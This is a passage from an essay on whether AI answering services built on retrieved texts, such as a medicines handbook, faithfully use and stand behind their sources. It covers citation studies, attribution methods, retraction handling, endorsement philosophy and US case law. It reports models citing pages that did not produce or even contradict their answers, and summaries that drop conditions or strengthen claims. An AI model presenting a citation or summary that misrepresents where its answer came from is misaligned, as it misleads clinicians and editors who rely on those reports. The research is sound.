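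*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) has the closest published result for a recent commercial model. The researchers collected 225 facts, including 62 from US drug labels, that had changed after the models' training, so a model that relies on its memory will give the old value. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. It answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly. Across all types of prompt, 2.6% of its answers cited a page that contradicted them. When the researchers gave every model the same search results, this rate was 1.0% for Luna and 9.4% for Qwen3-8B, the weakest open model tested.

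Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but they are also unsupported, so a good support check would catch them. Not every outdated answer came from memory, either. Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal five months after he had left the post, citing an old article on the company's own site. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often Luna cites a page that agrees with its memory. They may also be too low, because most prompts required a fixed answer line, which reduced Luna's approval of outdated claims by 17.5 percentage points in a separate check.

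The models often answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page, as Luna did in 53.6% of its own searches. When the researchers supplied the search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time if the model had opened no page and 1.3% if it cited a page it had opened. Putting the right page in the prompt helped even more. One open model, Gemma 4, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the page itself and none when the page was in the prompt. This is encouraging for services that give the model whole handbook entries, although the answer to a sports question is usually in the first line of the page, and drug labels are longer and harder to read.

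*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) covers two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the cited passages supported the answer, while the research team's own system, which checks and corrects citations, scored 0.758. The team concluded that the two commercial models had answered mostly from memory. That is plausible for the claims that went beyond the passages, but a support score can't show where the supported claims came from.

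Training can also change how much a model relies on what it retrieves. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes models that practised searching from the first stage of training. In a test with altered evidence, they appeared to rely on that evidence more than comparable models did.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes it add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. This technique, activation patching, shows which parts of the model affect the choice.

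For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The model's early layers match the "Uganda" in the question with the "Uganda" in the document. The middle layers carry this signal forward, and the late layers turn it into a preference for citing. If the same process produced the answer and the citation, the model's internal values at the answer word, "Kampala", should matter a great deal to the citation, but they were not among the strongest influences on it.

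When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model relevant to citing by 20%, it added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers stayed almost as accurate. They suggest that citing runs in parallel with answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names. This would explain why a few planted words can move a citation. It would also mean that a handbook service could link to the right entry because the entry contains the medicine's name, even when the dose came from the model's memory.

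The evidence for this account is still limited. It comes mostly from one small model, single-document prompts and simple questions built on one template. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap.

The nurse could also ask the service whether it took the dose from the handbook. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four open models answer that kind of question. After a model had answered a simple factual question, the researchers deleted or replaced the document's part of the cache, which stores the results of the model's earlier processing. The model's report of its source never changed, so it was not checking the document again. But when they replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from a run with a different document, the report matched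 that other run every time.

So the report depends on a trace that the model left while answering, which makes it more than a guess. But the trace may only record that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The results also come only from runs in which the report was right to begin with, so they don't show how often such reports are right.

### Measuring influence by removing passages

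If a passage influenced an answer, removing it should make the answer less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method for scoring every sentence in the prompt. Suppose the passages contain d sentences. Let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(v) be the probability that the model writes the original answer from the sentences that remain. The method removes random sets of sentences, computes f(v) for each set and fits the equation

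log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of sentence i. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting procedure favours setting most weights to zero. This keeps the number of trials low; in one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. If the model answered from memory, all the weights should be close to zero. If it misread a passage, the sentence it misread should have a large weight, even though a search for supporting text would miss that sentence.

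Repeating these trials for every answer is slow. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to predict the effect of removals from the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each earlier word. Training takes a lot of compute, but scoring a new answer afterward takes little.

Removing a passage is a weaker test when the same information is available elsewhere. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave GPT-5.2 100 questions that each required facts from several articles. It got 69% right with all the retrieved passages and 48% right without a key one. The remaining passages or the model's memory must have supplied the missing information. They also gave a smaller model 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. In 13.7% of these, removing either passage alone did no harm,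 but removing both made the model fail. Removing one passage at a time would make it look as if neither mattered. Handbooks would have the same problem because they often state a dose both in the entry and in a summary table.

### Why most warnings would be false alarms

An operator would ideally flag the answers that came from memory so that someone could check them. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of doing this using a standard measure, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

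Entailment models, the usual tool for checking support, averaged 0.51. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. That explanation holds in ordinary use but not in their experiment, because they had removed the remembered value from every passage. A good support checker should have detected that the cited passage gave a different year. The result therefore also shows that these entailment models are bad at detecting changed numbers, which should worry anyone who wants to use them to check doses.

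ContextCite, which was not designed for this purpose, scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The best signals averaged 0.79 by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value. But in real use nobody knows which value to suspect, and when the detector scanned every number in an answer, its score on one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The signal mostly measures whether the model could already answer without the passages, and models often follow the passages even when they could.

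Even a better detector would raise many false alarms, because claims from memory are fairly rare. Suppose that 5% of claims come from memory. A detector flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 80% of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 claims, 50 come from memory and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190. The share of flags that are right is

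40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

The editors would have to check 230 flagged claims to find 40 that came from memory, and they would miss another 10. If 15.7% of claims came from memory, as with Llama-3.1-8B, about 43% of the flags would be right. If only 1.2% did, under 5% of the flags would be right. For half the flags to be right when 5% of claims come from memory, the detector would need a specificity of about 96%.

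Abbas and colleagues show that if missing a claim from memory is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + c) of the flags are correct. If 17% are correct, c has to be almost 5. It could easily be that high for a medicines handbook if most claims from memory were wrong, but many are right, and editors can't tell from a flag which ones are wrong. In the researchers' own tests, at most 45% of the flags were correct.

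### When a true citation did no work

A current handbook entry is good evidence for a dose, however the model arrived at it. A nurse who opens the 2026 entry, reads all of it and finds the same dose for the same kind of patient is no worse off if the model didn't take the dose from that entry. Doctors, too, write down doses they remember and look up a reference afterwards. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce.

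A nurse who doesn't open the link takes it as a sign that the answer matches the handbook. If the model answers from memory, the two match only while its memory and the handbook happen to agree. In Walters and colleagues' results for questions that asked for a source, only 6 of 694 citations contradicted the answer when the answer was up to date, but 27 of 33 did when it was out of date. A service can therefore build a good record on facts that never change and still fail when a fact does change. Van Dort and Heuss point to research showing that even misleading explanations increase people's trust in an AI system's answers.

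The institution loses some of its power to correct mistakes. When the handbook's editors lowered the dose from 20 mg to 10 mg, they could replace the entry in the index, but they could not remove the old dose from the model's memory. If the model had been giving 20 mg from memory all along, its citations would have looked correct until the change, so the editors would have had no reason to suspect that their correction might not reach the nurse.

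The cause of an error also becomes harder to find. Worledge and colleagues note that a corroborating source doesn't explain why a model produced a claim, so it gives little help in correcting the model. Editors might rewrite a clear entry because the service keeps getting it wrong, even though the model isn't using the entry. The same researchers mention paying authors as a reason to measure a source's contribution. A publisher that earned a fee for each citation would be paid for answers its texts did not shape, and would probably receive complaints about those answers too.

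However, an institution should not want the model to follow its texts blindly. A service that did so would pass on the misprinted 100 mg, just as one of the models passed on the 1967 iPhone. The largest Qwen model was more useful in about a quarter of its cases, where it gave the value in the altered passages, added the one it remembered and said that the source might be wrong. The nurse would then see the misprinted 100 mg next to a warning that the usual dose is 10 mg, and she could call a pharmacist before giving the tablet.

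## What editors do to stand behind a text, and what a generated answer keeps of it

The handbook entry names an editor and gives the edition, the date and the trials behind the 100 mg dose. A pharmacist who doubts the dose can write to the editor, who can check the trials, correct the figure and publish a notice of the change. A chatbot's answer of "100 mg once daily" includes none of these details, although its link may lead back to the entry.

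### How editors keep a text answerable

Academic journals have the most detailed rules. Many follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on errors and misconduct. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) quotes COPE's definition of retraction as a way to warn readers about articles whose "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon", whether because of honest error or fraud. COPE updated its guidance in August 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, journals should retract an article when they cannot verify who wrote it or have serious concerns about accountability for the research. A journal can therefore retract an article because nobody can answer for it, even if nobody has shown that its results are wrong.

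When the evidence is inconclusive, for example while a university is still investigating, an editor can publish an expression of concern instead of a retraction, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics updates retraction guidelines* explains. CONCYTEC, Peru's science agency, quotes COPE's rules that retraction notices must identify the article by title and authors, link to it, appear promptly and be free to read.

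NISO, the US standards body for libraries and publishers, turned these principles into voluntary steps for publishers. The publisher adds "RETRACTED:" to the article's title, with a colon to distinguish the label from a title that merely begins with the word "retracted". It also watermarks the PDF, links the article and the notice to each other, and sends a machine-readable notice to the databases that received the article. The article usually stays online.

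NISO's practice has some gaps for services that answer questions. It doesn't cover ordinary corrections, such as a changed dose in a handbook. An expression of concern normally doesn't change the article's title, so a system that uses only the text could miss it. NISO also lists publishers, databases, libraries, readers and archives among the interested parties, but not AI services, although an operator that licenses a journal's archive is in much the same position as a database. Springer Nature, Wiley and the JAMA Network all license content to OpenEvidence and had people in the group that wrote the practice, so they know how to pass on such notices and could require operators to act on them.

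Reference works revise entries more often than they retract them. UpToDate names each topic's authors and editors, gives the dates of the last update and the last literature review, and grades many recommendations by their strength and the quality of the evidence.

Wikipedia does not rely on named experts, since most of its editors use pseudonyms. Its verifiability policy makes whoever adds or restores a statement responsible for citing a reliable source that directly supports it, and others may remove material that lacks a required citation. Earlier versions stay in a public history. Under the same rule, an operator whose model adds a sentence to an answer would have to make sure that the source supports it, rather than leave that work to the user with a reminder to "check important information."

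### From entry to passage to sentence

Suppose the 2026 handbook entry contains the dose, the kidney rule, a note that it applies to adults, a rating of the evidence as moderate and the name of a section editor. In June the editor adds a correction that extends the half dose to patients over 80. The operator splits the entry into passages, and the model writes "10 mg once daily".

| What the entry records | What happens when the operator splits it | What the nurse reads |
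|---|---|---|
| Edition and date | They survive only if the operator attaches them to every passage | No date |
| Adults only, half the dose in poor kidney function | Either limit may end up in another passage | A dose for anybody |
| Moderate evidence | The rating may end up in another passage | A dose that sounds settled |
| The section editor's name | It disappears if it stands only at the top of the page | Nobody to write to |
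| The June correction | It arrives when the operator next updates the index | Nothing, if she asked in May |

She can recover most of this by opening the link. But an answering service saves her time mainly because she doesn't have to open it, and an old link may lead to the old edition.

The model can also drop a condition stated in the passages it was given. Some systems shorten the fetched passages before the model answers, to save computation. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this shortening affects conditions. Its 1,364 cases were about invented people and places, so that no model could fill a gap from memory. In each case, one fact held only under a stated condition, and another paragraph said that it didn't hold otherwise. Models had to shorten about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to roughly 100, with prompts and examples tailored to the task.

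The condition survived in 85.2% of cases with the best model, Gemma-4-31B, in 83.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 50.1% with GPT-5.4-mini. With four programs built only for compression, it survived in 5.6% to 61.6% of cases. Cutting a text to a twenty-fifth of its length is severe. An operator with short handbook entries can avoid the problem by giving the model the whole entry.

Better models also leave gaps that are harder to notice. Man and colleagues looked at 991 cases across the whole benchmark in which all four Gemma 4 models left out something necessary. The smallest model left out exactly one fact in 15.8% of them, and the largest in 61.0%. A summary that lacks only the kidney rule looks complete, so a reader is less likely to notice the gap than if half the entry were missing.

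Doctors see the same pattern in summaries of patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians who used such summaries. Most of the feedback was positive. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. But one summary changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

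### Claims that grow stronger

A summary can also state a finding more broadly than the original article does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped a quantity ("75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), changed past tense to present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim of this kind were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts.

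Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries of 100 medical abstracts worse. With a simple prompt, 45 more summaries than original abstracts had a broad conclusion. With the prompt to avoid inaccuracies, 60 more did. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date. The measure is also strict, because a change from "was effective" to "is effective" counts even when the evidence justifies it. It fits handbooks less well than journal articles. A handbook entry already uses the present tense and recommends a dose, so an answer drawn from it could lose only the quantities and limits, while a service that answers from journal articles could make all three changes. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may find unqualified claims more credible than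 they should, and it still advises caution with summaries by ChatGPT-5.

Some of the exaggeration may come from which part of the article the operator has. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles stated their main result. In six of eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors tend to explain their doubts. A service that holds only abstracts would not have those passages. This finding rests on one model's ratings, which Thelwall chose not to compare with human ones because the study was about how a model reads the text.

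### The old edition and the retracted paper

If the 2024 handbook stays in the index, the model may receive both doses at once. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report. A single plausible but misleading document that contradicted the rest of the evidence could make an agent give a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly. The 2024 entry is very plausible, since the same editors wrote it and it was right at the time.

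Researchers have studied retracted articles much more than old editions. The two problems are similar because in both, the text reads well and only its status has changed. People also handle retractions badly. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) puts the share of citations to retracted publications that acknowledge the retraction at about 5%. Models train on that literature, in which researchers mostly cite retracted work as if it were sound.

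Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without web access. The models identified between 12% and 18% as retracted, usually for reasons that were partly or completely wrong. A comparison set of ordinary articles accidentally included three retracted ones with "RETRACTED:" in the title. Given the full text, the three models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Nine attempts is a very small sample, but the difference is so large that a label in the text clearly helps a model identify a retraction more than its memory does.

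Tools that can search should do better. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free ones between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five recent ones. For each article, they asked twice for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, and also asked twice whether it had been retracted and why.

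| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted article in an overview without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 6.7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16.0% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 22.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 10.7% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9.3% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 10.7% |
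| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25.3% |

SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus are made for research, yet none got all five answers right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools rely on fixed databases that nobody regularly compares with current retraction records, but they could not confirm this. The overview figures call for caution, because a tool that never mentioned a retracted article may simply not have found it.

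The researchers analysed OpenEvidence separately, since it covers only health care and had data on only some of the articles. It did well on the overviews and badly at identifying retractions. That would make sense if the company had deleted retracted articles from its collection, though the study doesn't establish this. Deleting them would help keep retracted findings out of later answers, but the service then couldn't warn a doctor who asks about a retracted paper by name.

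Flagging an article as retracted may not be enough. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted one article in the test, a report of a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet, and published a corrected version at the same time. A good answer would use the corrected version and mention that the original was retracted.

Chatbots are no better at checking a reference list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers but only about 4.5% of his namesakes'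 papers, which suggests that the author's reputation partly influenced their answers.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites another study, in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. It proposes a score that an operator could compute from public retraction data:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

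The denominator is at least 1, so an answer without citations doesn't cause a division by zero. Retractions are rare, so a system that cites broadly may score about 0.998 without checking anything. If 5 of 20 citations on a disputed treatment are retracted, the score for that topic is 0.75. The average over all topics wouldn't show this, so the operator has to test disputed topics separately.

### Why an answer is harder to correct than an article

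When the handbook's editors fix the misprint, everyone who opens the entry sees the corrected dose and the notice. The entry keeps the same address, and other readers can find the old error, complain about it or warn colleagues.

A generated answer has no such address. The service writes a new answer for each person, so the next person who asks may get different wording or a different dose. In the retraction tests, up to a quarter of ratings changed when the researchers repeated the same question. If a nurse reports a wrong answer, the editors may be unable to reproduce it. Other readers can't point out the mistake because they never saw the answer, and correcting the entry doesn't help anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

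There can be many such people even for an obscure entry. OpenEvidence's 270 million queries in 30 months average 9 million a month. If one answer in 100,000 drew on a particular wrong entry, a month's delay would affect about 90 clinicians.

### What could carry the record over

The easiest remedy is to label each passage with its entry identifier, edition, date, editor and current status. The search software can then exclude the 2024 edition before it reaches the model, and the interface can print "2026 edition, reviewed in March" beside the dose even if the model's answer omits it. GOV.UK Chat already has part of this, since a feed updates its index whenever someone changes a page, which helps people who ask after the change.

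However, NISO warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean that there are no concerns about an article, when the publisher may have been legally unable to state them. An index therefore needs at least three values: "flagged", "checked and clear", and "not checked". The operator also has to repeat the check, because an article may be retracted after it was found clear.

Flags in the index don't affect what a model learned in training. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking the finished answer against Crossref, which registers identifiers for publications, or against PubMed's retraction notices. This check catches a retracted article only if the answer cites it, so it misses cases where the model repeats the article's finding but cites something else.

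To notify past users of a correction, the operator would have to store each answer with its time, the model's version and the versions of the passages in the prompt. When the editors correct an entry, software could find the answers that used or cited the old version, test them against the new one, and notify users whose answers no longer agree with it. Many chat services keep a user's old conversations, but a saved conversation doesn't change when its source does. The drawbacks are that clinicians' questions may contain details about patients, anonymous users can't receive notices, and people will ignore notices that arrive too often. Notifying users still seems worthwhile for a tenfold error in a dose.

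Content-provenance standards address a narrower problem. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software computes a hash of a file, a short code that changes if the file changes. The publisher signs the hash together with statements about who made the file and how. Anyone can then check that the publisher signed those statements and that the file hasn't changed since.

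The signature doesn't certify that the contents are true or current. The 2024 handbook would still pass the check in 2026, and so would the edition with the misprint. The signature also doesn't cover a passage that a model has rewritten. The operator could sign the generated answer and list the handbook entry among its "ingredients", the standard's word for source material. This would help a nurse prove what the service told her. But the list would be the operator's own statement, and it would not show that the model used the entry or that the handbook's editors approved the answer.

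## Whether approving a source means endorsing what a system draws from it

A medical society that runs a service on its own handbook will be tempted to advertise the answers as the society's advice. If an answer harms a patient, the patient's lawyers will probably call it the society's advice too. Both would be relying on an argument like this one:

1. The society endorses the texts in its handbook.
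2. The service draws its answers only from those texts.
3. The society endorses whatever the service draws from texts it endorses.
4. So the society endorses the service's answers.

Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. But each premise is false in at least one of the handbook cases.

| Case | Premise that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The misprint | None | The society published 100 mg under its own name |
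| The old edition | The society endorses the texts | It endorsed 20 mg in 2024 but no longer does |
| The dropped condition | Endorsement passes from texts to answers | The editors never approved the full dose for patients with poor kidney function |
| The answer from memory | The service draws only on the texts | The dose came from the model's training |
| The combined entries | Endorsement passes from texts to answers | No editor approved advice on taking the two medicines together |

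The argument works only for the misprint. Endorsing a claim is a public act, so 100 mg was the society's position until it issued a correction, even though the editors never believed that was the dose.

An operator can delete the old edition, but journals are harder to deal with because they publish articles that contradict each other. NEJM Group's archive must contain trials with opposite conclusions, and the publisher can't hold both views. A journal's editors vouch that an article was good enough to publish, which is weaker than adopting its findings.

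No operator can yet guarantee that answers come only from the collection, either, since models sometimes answer from memory.

Suppose an operator solved both problems. The argument would then depend on whether endorsement really passes from texts to answers.

### Selection, paraphrase and combination

Even an exact quotation can misrepresent its source if it leaves out a condition. The editors wrote "10 mg once daily" for patients with normal kidney function. Without that limit, the quotation reads as advice for all patients, which the editors never gave.

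Paraphrase can change how firmly an institution stands behind a claim. Medical guideline panels often use "consider" for a weak recommendation and "offer" for a strong one. If a model changes "consider a lower dose in frail patients" to "give frail patients a lower dose", the sentence reads better, but it is now a stronger recommendation that the panel may have debated and voted down.

Combining entries can produce bad advice even if the model restates each one accurately. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, works best on an empty stomach, and so do iron tablets. A service that merged the two entries might tell a patient to take both before breakfast. But iron interferes with the absorption of levothyroxine, so doctors advise taking them hours apart. Each entry's advice on timing depends on the unstated condition that the patient isn't taking the other medicine at the same time. A good handbook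 warns about the interaction somewhere, but the retriever may not fetch the warning.

Narrowing the argument so that endorsement passes only to claims that the endorsed texts logically imply makes it much better, but it still fails. The narrower version excludes the three answers above, since the full texts don't imply any of them, and an operator with a good support check could come close to limiting a system's answers to implied claims. Philosophers worked out the two reasons it fails long before these systems existed.

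### Many safe sentences and one unsafe answer

Suppose a service writes an answer of 20 sentences, and each sentence has a 98% chance of being one that the handbook's editors would accept. If the chances are independent, the probability that the editors would accept all 20 is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So the editors would reject something in about one answer in three. For 95% of such answers to be entirely acceptable, each sentence would need a 99.74% chance of being acceptable.

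One bad retrieval can spoil several sentences in the same answer, so real errors are not independent and are concentrated in fewer answers. Without assuming independence, the share of entirely acceptable answers could be anywhere from 60% (if no two errors fall in the same answer) to 98% (if every sentence in a faulty answer is wrong). An operator who reports only accuracy per sentence therefore says little about how many answers an editor would sign.

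The same arithmetic applies to the handbook. If it makes 2,000 statements about doses and each is 99.9% certain, the chance that all of them are right is about 14%. The philosopher David Makinson described the resulting puzzle in "The Paradox of the Preface" (1965). An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

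One common response is to give up the rule that a person who reasonably believes each of many claims should also believe them all together. Each added claim brings a little more risk of error, so a conclusion drawn from many nearly certain premises can be doubtful. An answer that uses a dozen entries may follow logically from them and still deserve less confidence than any one of them. The editors could therefore endorse the entries but not the answer without contradicting themselves.

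A good objection to this is that an institution's endorsement may be less like a belief than a promise, in this case to justify each statement and correct it if it turns out to be wrong. People can keep a promise to repair every fault while expecting to find some. On this view, the society endorses its whole handbook, including the preface. That seems right, but the promise covers statements that the editors chose to print and can find again. It doesn't cover sentences that nobody at the society has seen, unless the society makes a further promise about those.

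### A conclusion that most of the authors reject

The other difficulty arises because institutions have more than one author. Suppose three doctors write the handbook's chapter on elderly patients and settle each point by majority vote. They all agree that the handbook should recommend a medicine for patients over 80 if and only if it is both effective and safe at that age.

| | Effective over 80? | Safe over 80? | Recommend it over 80? |
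|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author B | Yes | No | No |
| Author C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

One entry in the handbook states that the medicine is effective in patients over 80, and another states that it is safe. The agreed rule is in the introduction, but the handbook has no recommendation for this medicine. A nurse asks whether an 85-year-old patient should have it. The service combines the two entries with the rule and answers yes. This answer would pass a support check, because every premise is in the current edition and the reasoning is valid, but two of the three authors would have said no.

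Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this pattern, known as the discursive dilemma, in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002). They proved that no method of combining members' views on connected questions like these, including majority voting, can always produce a complete and consistent group view if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives all members equal weight, and treats all the questions alike.

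It is hard to say how often this would happen in practice. If each author were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on effectiveness and safety, the pattern in the table would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Authors who have read the same trials will usually agree more than this assumes.

A group can escape the dilemma by deciding in advance whether to vote on the premises and accept whatever follows or to vote directly on the recommendation and leave the reasons unsettled. Both methods are defensible, and some committees prefer the first because it gives them reasons they can publish. But choosing between them means choosing how the society forms its views. When the service combines the entries by itself, the operator's software in effect settles that choice, and the authors may not know there was a choice to make.

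### Whose words and whose position

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing" (1979) is useful here because it divides the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the one whose position they express. When a press officer reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is the principal.

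| Role | Printed entry | Word-for-word excerpt in the service | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animator | The handbook's website | The service | The service |
| Author | The section editor | The section editor | The model, under the operator's instructions |
| Principal | The society | The society | Disputed |

An excerpt, such as those from UpToDate's earlier search feature, changes only the animator, while a generated answer also changes the author. The answer's link to the handbook suggests that the society is the principal but doesn't establish that it is.

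The minister's case shows that a principal doesn't have to write the words. But the minister normally reads the speech first, or at least appoints the speechwriter and can fire them for getting the policy wrong. A society could similarly become the principal of a generated answer by having an editor approve it before the nurse sees it, though this would be far too slow for most questions. Or the society could authorise the service in advance, as a bank authorises its clerks to quote interest rates. Few institutions have explicitly said that they do this, and the UK government's disclaimer for GOV.UK Chat suggests that it does not.

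### The best case for endorsement

An institution can also authorise a service by what it does. If the medical society puts its name and logo on the service, sells subscriptions to nurses who trust that name, and keeps the power to test or withdraw the service, it has given nurses good reason to think it endorses the answers. Because this argument rests on the society's decision to put its name on the service, it holds whether or not approving the texts means endorsing the answers drawn from them. It also applies to answers that came from the model's memory.

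I find no way around this by disclaimer alone, and neither should the society.

A logo at the top of the screen leads nurses to trust the answer, and a small-print request to check it only partly reduces that trust.

The society thereby endorses the service, but not each answer it gives. A university that awards a degree vouches for the graduate's training without adopting everything the graduate later says. The society likewise vouches that it had good reason to think the service reliable. If it never tested the service, that claim is false from the first day, even if every answer so far has been right.

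How strongly a publisher's name implies endorsement of an AI system's answers depends on how the name got there. Wolters Kluwer chose to put the UpToDate name on Expert AI. A journal that licenses its archive to OpenEvidence is paid to lend its name to a product it doesn't run. Britannica says it never agreed to let Perplexity use its texts, so Perplexity's answers can't carry its endorsement, even if readers assume they do.

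### A seal of approval on slippery shoes

American courts heard disputes about endorsing other companies' products long before chatbots existed. In March 1966 a Californian shopper bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor while wearing them the same day, and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that said it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". She sued the shop, the importer and Hearst, alleging that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

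In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), Judge Ault held for a California appeal court that a woman who had bought shoes carrying Hearst's seal of approval could sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation. Because Hearst had "loaned its reputation" to help sell the shoes and earned money from doing so, it owed buyers ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though it had no contract with them. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court rejected this defence because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge of the product.

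The court also limited the claim by refusing to hold Hearst to a warranty or to strict liability, which applies even to a defendant who took every care. The seal implied at most that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. If one pair came out of the factory defective, only the companies that made and sold it could be liable on those grounds.

This fits the society's position well. Its name on the service implies that it tested a reasonable sample of answers, not that it read each one. The analogy is weaker for the kind of error involved. A faulty pair from a sound design is a factory accident, but a service that omits the kidney rule in 2% of relevant answers does so because of how it works. Competent testing would reveal that rate, and the society would then have to decide whether to put its name on a service with that rate of error.

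Hearst promised a replacement or refund if a product with its seal was defective, and the court held that this promise did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury. An institution's terms of use might not limit its liability either. A clear warning might still help the institution by making it less reasonable for a nurse to rely on an unchecked answer.

The court in *Hanberry* decided only that the case could go ahead, not that Hearst had been careless. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal later noted that the *Hanberry* court had confined the claim to negligent misrepresentation. *Hanberry* also concerned shoes, which are physical products, and courts often treat wrong information differently.

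How specific the endorsement is also matters. In *Levay v. AARP, Inc* (2019), the plaintiffs had bought insurance that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, endorsed in the insurers' advertisements. The court treated the endorsements as AARP's own statements. The plaintiffs had understood them to mean that the products were the "best" for older people, but the court found this too vague to sue over. By that reasoning, a society that calls its service "trusted" risks less than one that says every answer comes from the current edition, because a court can check the second claim.

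### Invented text under a publisher's name

Several publishers whose names appear without their consent have sued under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, claiming false designation of origin and dilution. False designation of origin covers the use of a name in commerce that is likely to confuse people about who produced, sponsored or approved something. Dilution protects only famous names, but the owner doesn't have to show confusion, just that the use is likely to make the name less distinctive or damage its reputation.

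In its complaint against Perplexity, Britannica (2025) objects to both invented text and undisclosed omissions under its name. The invented text resembles the answer from memory in the handbook example, and the omissions resemble the dropped condition. In one of the complaint's examples, a user asked for the exact passages from Britannica's article on druids, and Perplexity reproduced some paragraphs word for word but left out others without saying so. In another, an extract from the article on physics skipped the sections on relativistic mechanics and conservation laws.

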